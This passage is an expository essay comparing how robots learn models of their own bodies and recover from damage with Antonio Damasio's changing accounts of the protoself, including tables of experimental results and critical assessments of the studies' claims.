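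Using this model, the robot reached for a small lamp and got its hand within 10 cm of it in 44 of 50 trials. The study counted that distance as a success, a generous threshold even for a hand 14 cm long. The model contains no physics, so it predicts where the legs would be in a given posture but not whether the robot would fall over. The researchers therefore supported the robot while it imitated a person's whole-body movements.

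Chen and colleagues define the self operationally, as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's "internal state". This state consists of joint angles, orientation and position. It is internal only in that the robot has private access to it, and it includes nothing interoceptive. Lipson makes a similarly modest claim in Columbia Engineering's announcement of the small arm's shape model, where he calls self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness, but "trivial compared to that of humans".

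### Predicting the robot's own motion

In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) mounted a camera on a four-legged robot with twelve motors and aimed it at the ground. Their network takes five successive greyscale images and the next twelve motor commands, and predicts the changes in the robot's position along three axes and in its orientation about three axes.

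None of these numbers describes the robot's shape. The length of a leg affects how far a command moves the robot, so the network's weights must reflect it, but nobody can query the model for that length or the space the leg occupies. The model is more like the 2019 forward model than the occupancy models, but it predicts the movement of the whole robot instead of a gripper.

To walk, the robot generates 100 candidate commands, predicts the result of each and carries out the one that best serves its current goal, such as moving forward. It repeats this about five times a second. In simulated forward walking, the mean prediction error was 0.0031 for a network that used commands alone and 0.0024 for one that also used an inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation. With the camera, the error was between 0.0014 and 0.0019, depending on the floor's texture. Predictions made with the camera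 were also the most accurate for turning and walking backwards, although the errors varied a lot from one prediction to the next.

Here an exteroceptive sensor does a proprioceptive job. If the pattern on the floor moves backwards in the image, the robot is moving forwards.

The paper's claim that the robot learned without any prior knowledge of its own body is true of the network when it started, but the network learned in a simulator where the researchers had already put the main body's exact outer shape and the components' measured masses. They retrained it on data from the real robot only after a leg had broken.

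### How each point responds to a command

The occupancy models all need joint angles, and a soft robot may have no joints to measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, therefore trained a network to predict, from a camera image, how each point on a robot would move if its commands changed slightly. *Nature* published the work in 2025. They call the model a neural Jacobian field:

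δx = J(x, I) δu

In this equation, δu is a small change in the motor commands, I is the camera image and δx is the resulting movement of the point x. J is a Jacobian matrix, a table of numbers with one column for each command. The network produces one for every point.

If a fingertip is 8 cm from its knuckle, turning the knuckle by one degree moves the tip by about 1.4 mm. The tip's column for the knuckle motor therefore has a size of about 1.4 mm per degree. Its column for the thumb motor is zero, because that motor doesn't move the tip. The model predicts that turning the knuckle by 3 degrees will move the tip by about 4.2 mm. The controller uses the same relation in reverse, so to move the tip by 7 mm, it turns the knuckle by about 5 degrees.

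For training, each robot carried out random commands for two to three hours in front of twelve depth cameras. Standard software measured how far each part of the image shifted after a command. The network predicted the movement in three dimensions from one camera's image, and training compared this prediction with the shift recorded by another camera. People chose a safe range for each command, but nobody specified which motor moved which part.

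After training, one camera is enough for control. Li and colleagues tested the method on four robots:

- a commercial hand with 16 joints, which opened and closed with errors below 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip (its joint sensors served only to check the result);
- an educational arm that cost $270 and had a lot of play in its joints, which reached its target positions with an average error under 6 mm;
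- a soft, wrist-like platform, which came within 7.3 mm of its target after the researchers had attached 350 g of weights, without retraining;
- a 3D-printed pneumatic hand made of soft and rigid materials, which picked up a tool and pushed an apple with it.

A Jacobian field is a weaker substitute for the body than an occupancy model because it needs a current image and is reliable only for small changes, whereas a trained occupancy model needs only joint angles. Some causes of movement are also invisible. For example, the same leg command can push a robot forward when its foot is touching the ground but only wave the leg when it isn't, and an outside camera may not show whether there is contact. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors.

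A successor, *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (May 2026), drops the three-dimensional model and predicts only how each pixel would shift in the image. A separate video model generates a short clip of the robot doing a task, and the Jacobian network converts the movement between frames into motor commands. In simulation, this system succeeded in 70% of trials turning a cube in a 16-joint hand and 94% of trials with an arm. A network that predicted commands directly from pairs of frames failed every trial in both cases.

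*Learning a Resolution-Consistent Jacobian Field for Bio-Inspired Rigid-Soft Finger* (2026) reports that most models of this kind can predict a large movement less accurately when software divides it into small steps and recalculates the Jacobian after each one. In principle, this should make the prediction more accurate, but existing networks learn separate values at the points in the training data, and these don't form a field that is reliable in between.

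### What the models leave out

Like the small arm's shape model, the other models don't take in or predict motor temperature or battery charge. Wear can affect a model only after changing how the robot looks or moves.

When several postures would put the silhouette-trained arm's tip in the right place, Hu and colleagues' planner picks the one that needs the least movement, partly to reduce wear and energy use. The designers wrote this rule into the planner, but the self-model contains neither quantity. For future work on flexible robots, Hu and colleagues also propose adding sensors for joint torque or motor current. Motor current would be closer to a measurement of the robot's internal condition, although they want it to model how the body's shape and movement change under load.

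| Robot | Sensors | What the model predicts | What people supply beforehand | What it omits, besides motor heat, charge and wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-joint arm, 2019 (Evarts) | Records of its own random trajectories | Position of the gripper | The choice of what to predict | Shape of the rest of the arm |
| Small arm with shape model (Chen and colleagues) | Joint angles; five depth cameras in training | Distance from any point to the body's surface | Camera calibration, limits of the scene | Weight and forces |
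| Arm trained on silhouettes (Hu and colleagues) | Joint angles; one colour camera in training | Points the body fills, and which of them the camera can view | Rotations of the first two joints, camera position, robot's colours | Weight and forces |
| 29-joint humanoid (Chen and colleagues) | Joint angles, orientation, position; one outside camera | Which outline is the robot's; points its body fills | Camera calibration, outlining software, grouping of joints by body region | Gravity, contact, balance |
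| Four-legged robot (Hu and colleagues) | One camera on the body | Change in the robot's position and orientation | Simulated body with measured masses, range of safe gaits | Shape, as something one can query |
| Two hands, soft platform, low-cost arm (Li and colleagues) | Twelve depth cameras in training, one camera in use | Movement of each point after a small change in commands | Camera calibration, safe range of commands | Touch and hidden contact |
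| Arm and 16-joint hand (*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*) | Cameras | Shift of each pixel after a small change in commands | Software that measures image motion | Depth |
| Two arms and a simulated four-legged robot (Chen and Tan) | Joint angles, colour cameras, a few measured positions of the arm's tip or the feet | Appearance, joint axes and position of each part | Order in which the parts connect, camera calibration, outlines of the robot | Mass and contact |

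## Recovering from damage with and without a self-model

A self-model that has learned an intact body keeps predicting an intact body after a part breaks. Its errors then become useful, because they are evidence that the body has changed. The camera-based systems from Lipson's group recover in roughly the same way:

1. The model predicts the robot's shape or movement for a given command.
2. Software compares the prediction with what the cameras record.
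3. If the error passes a threshold, the software flags an anomaly.
4. The robot makes random movements to produce new data.
5. The network continues training on the new data.
6. The planner chooses actions with the updated model.

The third step is the least developed. The published tests rely on a large gap between the errors before and after damage and don't give a numerical threshold, which a robot working alone would need. If the legged robot with a camera on its body checked for damage at each of its roughly five commands a second, and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, it would stop to retrain about every 200 seconds. Waiting for several large errors in a row would prevent most false alarms but delay detection.

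### A dead motor, a bent link and a short leg

Chen and colleagues tested two changes to the arm whose shape they had modelled with five depth cameras. First, they unplugged the data cable of the second-last motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. In a separate test, they attached a plastic stick to the arm's tip, which lengthened the arm without breaking anything. Both times, the old model's error was clearly larger than for the intact arm with the same joint commands.

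Their software is also designed to identify what has changed. It searches for the joint angles at which the old model best reproduces the observed shape, and compares these with the commanded angles. Suppose the commands are 20, −40, 30 and 10 degrees, and the best match is 21, −39, 90 and 11. Only the third joint is far from its commanded angle, so the fault is there. When the arm had the stick attached, the inferred angles stayed close to the commands, so the software diagnosed a change in the body's shape rather than a motor fault.

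The software can diagnose only a broken motor or a changed shape, and Chen and colleagues leave combinations for later work. They also claim that a single three-dimensional observation is enough to identify the change. One observation can show that a joint is in the wrong position, but it takes at least two, with different commands, to distinguish a joint that is stuck at 90 degrees from one that always turns 60 degrees too far.

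The model needed 50 new poses to recover, compared with nearly 8,000 in the original dataset. Retraining took 8.13 minutes on average, and recording the new poses would add nearly seven more at about 8 seconds each. The researchers measured recovery by the accuracy of the model's predictions and did not have the altered arm repeat the ball-touching task.

To imitate damage from an overload, Hu and colleagues replaced a straight link with a 3D-printed bent one in the arm they had modelled from silhouettes. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 post-damage samples and plotted how the error fell in each case. After retraining, the predicted shape matched the bent arm, but the researchers don't say how few samples would be enough. The largest amount equals the whole dataset for the original model, so retraining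 on that many samples saves no data compared with learning the body from scratch.

The method doesn't identify which link has bent. If a collision tilted the axis of either of the first two joints, retraining couldn't fully correct the model, because those joints' rotations are built into it.

Hu and colleagues replaced the legged robot's right hind leg with one whose end link they had cut in half. With the old self-model, the robot veered to the right when it was supposed to walk straight. To detect this without outside help, the robot has to measure its actual motion as well as predict it. A second network uses seven successive camera images, but not the motor commands, to estimate how the robot has just moved. A large difference between this estimate and the predicted motion can trigger an alarm or start the recovery.

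The robot moved at random for about 30 minutes and recorded 7,000 steps, far fewer than the 400,000 simulated steps used to train the original model. The second network supplied the correct answers for retraining. The prediction error fell, and the robot walked forward again.

The software compares only changes in the trunk's position and orientation, so it can't identify which leg is short. A slippery floor could presumably cause a similar mismatch. The two networks could also share an error, as the Cornell robot's candidate bodies could. The second network learned from simulated images of an intact robot, but a short leg changes the camera's height and tilt. If this biases the measured motion, retraining will give the self-model the same bias.

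### Finding a new gait by trial and error

These systems update a model of the body before they plan new actions, as the Cornell robot did after losing part of a leg. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues skipped diagnosing the damage. They argue that self-diagnosis needs expensive sensors, covers only the faults engineers have anticipated and is often wrong. They cite the Cornell robot to support the last point, which is fair because most of its runs ended with the wrong topology.

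Their method prepares a large library of behaviours in advance. A gait for their six-legged robot consists of 36 numbers, which control the timing and size of its joint movements. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, using five levels from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. A search program varied gaits at random in a simulation of the intact robot and kept the fastest of each type. After 40 million simulated trials, or about two weeks of computing, the library, called a "behaviour-performance map", contained about 13,000 gaits with their expected speeds. This computation is needed only once for each robot design.

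When its performance drops, the robot tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed with a depth camera. The software then corrects the expected speeds of similar gaits. If the measurement is exact, the correction after the first trial is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) [p − P(χ)],

where P(x) is the speed the map predicts for gait x, χ is the gait the robot tried, p is its measured speed and k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are very different.

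Suppose the map predicts 0.32 m/s for gait A, 0.30 for gait B and 0.25 for gait C. The damaged robot tries A and reaches only 0.05 m/s, 0.27 less than predicted. B has a similarity of 0.9 to A, so its predicted speed falls to 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.06. C has a similarity of only 0.1 to A, so its predicted speed falls only to 0.22. The robot therefore tries C next, although the original map ranked it last. The real software also gives some preference to gaits whose speeds are still uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait.

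Cully and colleagues ran the method 40 times in each of six conditions and compared it with a standard hand-designed gait. These are the median speeds:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
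| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with a damaged or missing leg, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find a new gait. The slowest runs took over two minutes. The same approach worked on an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of joint damage, the arm usually found a solution in under 30 seconds.

The robot depended on a model of its body, since its map of gaits and their predicted speeds came from a simulation, but it never updated that model. When its middle left leg was missing, most of the gaits that still had high predicted speeds hardly used that leg. An engineer could guess from the updated map which leg was gone, though the software needed only the speeds.

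This approach requires the library to contain a gait that still works on the damaged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) makes this point about a later version of the method, which assumes that some of the intact robot's gaits will still work after damage. That assumption holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. Another problem is that a gait that does well in a short trial may do badly over a longer walk. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, therefore profiles how each gait performs over continued use, including survival and energy use, and reports better final gaits in all three classes of damage tested.

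### Adapting while walking

Some newer controllers don't need to stop for trials. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. The network receives no description of the body it controls. It chooses the next joint positions from recent sensor readings and commands, which can go back about 18 seconds in a six-layer version.

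The researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on its other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds, although the training had included no three-legged robots. They also cut off the lower legs of a robot. It stepped in place at first, then after 7 to 8 seconds began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward (a caption in the paper instead gives "tens of seconds"). The researchers gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

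The robot in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) explicitly estimates properties of its own body. One network uses the last 0.4 seconds of readings and commands to estimate the trunk's mass and how far each joint can move. A second network uses these estimates to choose the gait. When the researchers restricted a real robot's front right leg to 30% of its normal range, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 when the second network was still given the description of an intact robot. The robot used the stiff leg as a crutch. At 10% of the normal range, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with the estimates and in none with the intact description, so the paper's claim of stable walking with a "fully locked leg" is overstated.

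In simulation, this method generally did better than a controller that, like LocoFormer, goes directly from history to action. A version that replaced the joint estimates with a learned code also did well, so the gait controller evidently works without physical quantities that engineers can read, though these make the robot easier to check.

### Modelling damage in a soft actuator

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) divides most research on damage into self-modelling and control adaptation. In self-modelling, a robot learns a model of its own dynamics from its interactions with the environment. In control adaptation, it uses those interactions to find an effective way of acting without first modelling its own configuration. The camera-based systems fit the description of self-modelling, and the six-legged robot and LocoFormer fit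 that of control adaptation. Li, Ai and colleagues' robot has features of both, because it estimates a few properties of its body to select a gait.

Avtges and colleagues needed a self-model because they wanted a damaged robot to sense forces, which a better gait or policy doesn't let it do. Their actuators are plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when a motor twists them. The lattice is an architected material, which means that its mechanical properties come largely from its designed internal structure. Software can estimate the force on a tube from how the tube has deformed, but a cut in the lattice changes the relation between force and deformation.

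A list of 54 zeros and ones represents the damage, with one digit for each place where someone could cut or melt the lattice. A network compresses this list into three numbers. A second network predicts the forces and torques from those numbers and the tube's deformation. Before use, the software selects 30 representative damage codes. After real damage, it looks for the weighted combination of their 30 predictions that best fits the measured forces. For example, if one code predicted 2 N and another 4 N, and the measured force was 3.5 N, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would fit.

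Neither network needs retraining, so adapting a single tube takes 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection. In tests with cuts all over the lattice, adaptation reduced the squared sensing error by 87% on average. The researchers also built a soft wrist from six tubes, which adapted with 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. The adapted model's errors were on average 49% lower than those of models fitted to the wrist in a different state of damage or repair.

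The researchers then mounted the wrist on a robot arm, which had to slide it along a curved surface using only the wrist's force estimates. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one tube and cut another, the wrist soon lost contact and did not finish. With adaptation, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The method needs reference forces to adapt, either from a separate sensor or from a known weight that the robot picks up.

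The model represents the effects of damage but doesn't identify the damage itself, since a mixture of 30 codes doesn't have to correspond to the actual cuts. The researchers also mended some cut tubes with glue. The glue reconnected every strut, but the tubes' stiffness differed from the original by about 9%, and their codes differed from the ones they had when intact. The codes therefore seem to follow how a tube behaves more closely than which struts are broken.

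### When recovery is evidence of a body representation

Recovery by itself is weak evidence that a robot represents its body. The six-legged robot walked again after about a minute, although it had only ever modelled its intact body. Someone who saw only the new gait could not tell whether the robot had revised a model or tried gaits until one worked.

The evidence for a self-model is stronger if one model supports several tasks. The small arm's shape model helped it touch a ball, avoid a cube and identify a dead motor, although researchers hadn't trained the model for any of these tasks. The six-legged robot's map, by contrast, ranks gaits by speed and can't predict whether a leg will hit a shelf. But in the camera studies, researchers did not test the repaired models on several tasks. They checked the predictions of the two arms' models, and the damaged legged robot only walked forward.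 A more convincing experiment would retrain an arm's model on random movements after damage, then use it for reaching and avoiding obstacles without further training.

Locating a fault correctly can also be good evidence that a robot represents its body, depending on how the robot does it. A program could learn from labelled examples that a certain vibration means a fault in motor 3, without representing how motor 3 connects to anything else. Chen and colleagues' diagnosis is stronger evidence because it came from the same model the arm used for planning. Failing to locate a fault is not strong evidence against a body representation, because the soft tube's model and the legged robot's model both adjusted to a changed body without identifying the broken part.

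A controller with no explicit body model might still represent the body in its internal activity. Liu and colleagues recorded the average output of one layer of their network over 4,096 simulated runs with four kinds of humanoid. The outputs were similar during the first second, but by five seconds they had formed a separate cluster for each body. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network forms stable internal models of particular bodies. The clusters show that the network's activity contains information about which robot it is controlling, but they don't show that the network uses this information. Different bodies also move differently, so the clusters could reflect the movements.

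Changing the internal activity would be a more direct test. If researchers gave an undamaged robot's network the activity typical of a locked knee and the robot began to limp, that activity would be functioning as a representation of the knee. The comparison by Li, Ai and colleagues comes close to this test. Their gait controller failed more often on a restricted leg when it had the description of an intact robot than when it had the updated estimate, so the estimate influenced the gait as a representation of the body should.

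## What the protoself maps

The protoself, unlike a robot's self-model, is supposed to give the rest of the mind a stable reference point. In *Mental self*, Damasio (2003) illustrates why the body suits this role with the example of a reader looking up from a page. The visual parts of the brain switch from mapping the page to mapping the room, while the parts that map the body continue as before because the body is always their object.

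Damasio has changed his description of the protoself, his proposed foundation for the self, several times since 1999. The changes matter for a comparison with robots because they affect how much of the protoself concerns the body's shape.

### The 1999 definition

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio defines the proto-self (he later dropped the hyphen) as a collection of neural patterns that map "the state of the physical structure of the organism in its many dimensions". The body signals he describes, which he groups into three divisions, cover much more than the body's shape.

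One division covers the viscera and the internal milieu, which is the chemical environment of the body's cells. Some of its signals reach the brain without nerves, because neurons in the brain stem and hypothalamus respond directly to chemicals in the blood. Acidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide affect the brain both through the blood and through nerves. The division also carries signals about pain anywhere in the body and about the state of the smooth muscle in the gut and blood vessels. Damasio counts the skin as a viscus, the largest one, because its blood vessels help regulate temperature.

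The vestibular and musculoskeletal division, which covers proprioception and balance, conveys the state of the muscles that move the skeleton and the body's position in space. The fine-touch division mostly conveys properties of outside objects, such as texture, form and weight, based on changes in the skin's surface.

If someone treads barefoot on a stone and twists an ankle, the visceral division carries the pain, the musculoskeletal division carries the angle of the foot, and fine touch carries the roughness of the stone. Damasio places the musculoskeletal division "somewhat in between" the other two because it can express an internal state or help to describe the outside world. He also notes that signals from the interior never stop, whereas signals from the muscles and skeleton reach the brain under most conditions.

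Damasio considers three groups of brain structures necessary for the proto-self. The first is several nuclei (clusters of neurons) in the brain stem that both map the state of the body and regulate it. The second is the hypothalamus, which tracks glucose, water, hormones and other aspects of the internal milieu, and the neighbouring basal forebrain. The third is in the cerebral cortex and includes the insula, a region hidden in a deep fold at the side of the brain, and parts of the somatosensory (body-sensing) cortex. Damasio suggests that the right-hemisphere areas of this group hold the cortex's most integrated representation of the body's current internal state, along with a representation of "the invariant design of the musculoskeletal frame".

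The body's fixed layout was therefore part of the proto-self from the start. But Damasio also lists structures that the proto-self doesn't require, and these make up most of the central nervous system. They include the cortical areas for vision, hearing and fine touch, the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum. Fine movement depends on the cerebellum, so on this account a structure can be essential for controlling the body without being part of the proto-self.

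The two lists make the hypothesis testable. Damage to structures on the first list should disrupt consciousness, and damage to those on the second should leave it intact. Damasio describes a patient, Emily, with damage to visual areas on both sides of the brain. She couldn't recognise her own face in a mirror and inferred that it was hers because she was standing there. She recognised a recording of her voice immediately. She was fully conscious and aware that she couldn't recognise faces. Her case fits the prediction, although many other theories of consciousness would predict the same. It also suggests that a person can have an intact proto-self without recognising their own face.

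### Three kinds of map and the first feelings

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio defines the protoself as an integrated collection of neural patterns that map the most stable aspects of the organism's physical structure (quoted in Good Medicine's *Antonio Damasio's "Self comes to mind"*, 2011). The emphasis on stability and the division of the maps into three kinds are new.

Master interoceptive maps represent the body's interior. Seba Health's *Proto Self* quotes a passage in which Damasio places them in the upper brain stem and the insula. Master organism maps are a schema of the whole body, with its head, trunk and limbs. They are the part of the protoself that most resembles a body schema or a robot's self-model.

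The remaining maps represent the sensory portals, the parts of the body around the eyes, ears and other sense organs. The portal for the eyes, for example, includes the muscles that focus the lens, turn the eyeball and hold the head in position. The state of these muscles indicates where a person is looking from and in which direction, so it can give an image a point of view. Damasio assigns the portal maps to the somatosensory cortices and the frontal eye fields, a cortical region that helps direct gaze.

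Damasio describes the basic state of the protoself as an average of its interoceptive and sensory-portal components. He can't mean an arithmetic average, since blood acidity and eye position have no common unit. In his account, the maps stay in different parts of the brain and exchange signals within the same time window, so no single region has to combine them.

The average leaves out the master organism maps. The omission may be only shorthand, but it fits the new emphasis on stability. A person's legs grow to several times their length at birth, while body temperature has to stay within nearly the same few degrees throughout life, so a map of the interior is more likely to stay the same as the body grows.

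The 2010 book also makes a larger change. In 1999, Damasio wrote that we are not conscious of the proto-self, but he now proposes that whenever a person is awake, it spontaneously produces primordial feelings, which are wordless feelings of one's own living body. In the passages collected by Tougaw, he says these feelings vary along dimensions such as pleasure to pain and originate in the brain stem rather than the cortex. He names two nuclei that receive signals from the body, the nucleus tractus solitarius and the parabrachial nucleus.

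Such feelings would come from the interior maps for three reasons. Signals from the interior are continuous, as a feeling of existence would have to be. They also have valence, which the position of a limb usually lacks; when a stretch feels pleasant, the person is also getting signals from the interior. Finally, the brain-stem nuclei that map the interior help to regulate it, so the map is closely tied to whatever will correct a problem there.

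The interior and the body frame overlap somewhat, however. Damasio asks readers to imagine a state of pleasure or anguish and list the parts of the body that change, and his own list includes muscles along with glands, heart, circulation, breathing, gut and skin. A muscle can therefore contribute to a feeling through its tension and to a map of posture through its length.

Damasio also came to put less emphasis on the cortex. In 1999, he regarded the brain stem as the most critical level but listed the cortical areas as necessary too. In 2010, he wrote that the brain stem can provide an operational protoself even when the cortical component is extensively compromised. This doesn't quite show that a protoself can work without a map of the fixed design of the muscles and skeleton. The cortical component had included that design, but proprioceptive signals form maps at many levels from the spinal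 cord upwards, and the brain stem may have its own map of it.

### How the core self and autobiographical self arise

The protoself is not yet a self that knows anything. Damasio explains the next step with the example of a car speeding towards someone. As the image of the car grows on the retina, muscles adjust the eyes, head and trunk to keep it in focus. Fear changes the state of the heart, gut and skin. All these changes alter the maps that make up the protoself.

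Damasio argues that this is still not enough for consciousness. The brain must also represent the relation between the car and the changes in the body. It uses a second-order map, which represents the protoself and the object together in the order of events. He compares the result to a story without words that begins with the organism in its initial state, continues with the object's arrival and ends with the organism changed. The process also enhances the image of the car, so the car stands out from its surroundings.

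Feeling plays a larger part in the sequence in the 2010 version. The change in the protoself turns the primordial feeling into a feeling of knowing the object, and this feeling draws attention to the object. In the passages that Good Medicine quotes, Damasio says this gives the mind a "protagonist", someone to whom the events are happening.

The protoself maps changes in both the muscles and the viscera, in proportions that depend on the object perceived. Damasio uses the example of curare, a paralysing drug, to show that the muscular changes aren't essential. Curare blocks the receptors through which nerves move the skeletal muscles, but leaves the visceral muscles involved in emotion free to respond. A person under curare can't turn towards an object or flinch from it, but the object can still cause changes inside the body. On his account, these internal changes are enough to rule out a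 "pure" perception that leaves the organism unaffected.

Someone who watches the same car from a third-floor window may be alarmed too, but their eyes and neck adjust differently. The visceral changes record that the car matters. The body frame adds muscular and vestibular changes, which help to record where the observer is in relation to the car.

The autobiographical self arises from the same mechanism acting on memories. Damasio thinks a person's memory of an object includes its look or sound, the movements they made to perceive it, and their emotional reaction to it. Remembering a childhood home can therefore change the protoself and produce a core self, much as seeing it would. When many remembered events and expectations interact with the protoself in this way, the resulting pulses of core self make up an autobiographical self.

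The autobiographical self needs structures that the protoself does not, including the hippocampus and parts of the temporal and frontal cortex. It can also vary while the core self stays the same. Seba Health quotes Damasio's claim that patients who display more than one autobiographical self still have only one core self.

### Where the later accounts put the body frame

In his 2021 book *Feeling & Knowing*, Damasio writes that the state of the organism animates the self, the body frame anchors it, and the perspective provided by senses such as vision and hearing eventually orients it. The state, body frame and perspective correspond quite well to the interoceptive, organism and portal maps he described in 2010, although he doesn't draw the parallel in the text that Nautilus published.

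The anchor metaphor suggests that the muscles and skeleton hold the self in place, while its liveliness comes from the interior. In the same text, Damasio separates interoception from proprioception. But the overlap from 2010 remains in his list of what feelings convey, which starts with whether the muscles are tense or relaxed and goes on to whether the stomach is full or empty.

In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) describe the origin of the self with two ingredients instead of three. The first is homeostatic feeling, which they call the "inaugural" event of consciousness. The second is a set of images of the surroundings, such as sights and sounds. Together these give the felt organism a perspective on its surroundings, which they say is "in all likelihood" the biological origin of the self. They don't list the body frame as an ingredient, but a visual perspective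 needs a point of origin, and the brain presumably needs information about the head and eyes to locate it.

They also point out that the whole nervous system lies inside the body. When an injury causes pain, the nervous system can respond chemically to both the damage and the pain. It has no comparable relation with the outside world. This is a good reason to treat the body differently from its surroundings, but it doesn't separate the interior from the frame, because the nervous system can also respond to a signal that an arm is bent by straightening the arm.

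In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) divide the conscious mind into two parts. The "feeling mind" consists of homeostatic feelings. The "modern mind", which they think evolved later, consists of perceptions of the outside world and of one's own movements, along with reflection and language. This division groups proprioception with exteroception, whereas Damasio had placed it between interoception and exteroception in 1999.

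Singer and Damasio base the division on how the nerves work. Most interoceptive fibres lack myelin, which insulates a fibre and speeds up its signals. Myelinated fibres carry all-or-nothing impulses, which Singer and Damasio compare to digital signals. The vagus nerve connects the brain stem with the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. About 80% of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, and in mammals about 80% of all its fibres are unmyelinated.

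A signal in an unmyelinated fibre typically takes a second to travel one metre, while a signal in the fast fibres that report muscle length takes about a hundredth of a second. A one-second delay could be disastrous for someone who has tripped, but it makes little difference to the detection of low blood sugar.

According to Singer and Damasio, what unmyelinated fibres lose in speed they gain in contact with the body. Three mechanisms matter here:

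- In volume transmission, chemicals spread through the fluid around a fibre and affect it along its length, without a dedicated synapse. They may cause voltage changes too small to trigger an impulse but large enough to alter how much transmitter the fibre releases later. This would make the signal graded, or "analogue".
- In ephaptic coupling, the electric field of one active fibre influences its neighbours. Fibres in the vagus nerve lie very close together, which would favour such effects.
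- In a few brain regions, gaps in the blood–brain barrier let neurons sample the blood directly. One of these regions, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, responds to salt levels and helps to control the kidneys through the hypothalamus.

Singer and Damasio say that the body and nervous system "comingle" in these places, so the signals are a mixture of both. The outward-facing senses instead produce something more like a sketch of an object that stays separate from the nervous system.

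The evidence for the three mechanisms is uneven. The gaps in the barrier are established anatomy. Experiments have shown that several substances, including serotonin and ATP, act in the vagus nerve outside ordinary synapses, but few studies have identified the chemicals involved. Ephaptic coupling occurs in other nervous tissue, and Singer and Damasio call it plausible in the interoceptive system but ask for research to confirm it. They also tentatively suggest that the vagus nerve mainly carries signals within the normal range and the spinal cord mainly carries alarms. They propose that all this produces feelings and that feelings are the foundation of consciousness, but experiments have not established either claim.

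Smell and vision, which sense the outside world, are also awkward cases for a theory based on fibre type. The nerve fibres that carry smell to the brain are unmyelinated and tightly bundled, and the light-sensitive cells in the eye produce graded voltages instead of all-or-nothing impulses. Singer and Damasio accept that some analogue signalling occurs in the modern mind, so these cases don't refute their theory. But the cases show that neither missing myelin nor analogue signalling is enough to make a signal a homeostatic feeling. The better candidate in their theory is direct contact with the chemistry inside a living body, which the eye's receptors don't detect.

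Singer and Damasio also write that the properties exteroception registers are not part of the self, except when people look at their own body, directly or in a mirror. The sight of one's arm moving can therefore contribute to the self, although they otherwise count information about voluntary movements as information about the surroundings. It is hard to see why an arm should belong to the self when its owner looks at it but not when its owner senses its position in the dark.

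Damasio's latest book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, came out in 2026. In his September interview with Nautilus, he says his account has become clearer about the mechanism since 2022. He traces consciousness to images of the body's interior, which he says come from the brain stem and interoceptive system, whereas the cerebral cortex provides images of the world. His main evidence is that brain-stem damage abolishes consciousness in a way that cortical damage does not. He says consciousness includes a sense that one's life animates a single body, but he doesn't mention the body frame or the position of the limbs.

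### What changed and what did not

| Account | The interior | Muscles, skeleton and posture |
|---|---|---|
| *The Feeling of What Happens*, 1999 | Signals to the brain without pause | In the protoself, between interior and outside world |
| *Self Comes to Mind*, 2010 | Gives rise to primordial feelings | In the protoself, as organism maps and portal maps |
| *Feeling & Knowing*, 2021 | Animates the self | Anchor the self |
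| Damasio and Damasio, 2024 | Provides the feelings with which consciousness begins | Not a stated ingredient |
| Singer and Damasio, 2025 | Provides the basis of subjectivity | Proprioception grouped with exteroception |
| Nautilus interview, 2026 | Provides the images from which consciousness comes | Not mentioned |

Damasio puts the body's interior first in every version of the protoself. He is less consistent about the body's shape, which has on the whole become less important in his accounts. But the evidence doesn't show that he has removed it from the self. His recent papers are mainly about what makes a mind conscious, a narrower question than what the protoself maps. He could consistently hold that maps of the body's frame are part of the self's foundation but don't make the self felt. He doesn't explicitly withdraw the organism maps in any of the later accounts, and a short interview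 is weak evidence that he has abandoned anything.

Damasio also changed his account of where consciousness begins. In 1999, he placed it at the second-order map that relates an object to the organism. By 2010, he held that the protoself produces feelings, and Singer and Damasio describe homeostatic feelings as "spontaneously conscious". An organism would then not need to map its relation to an object in order to feel.

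### The step from a map to an experience

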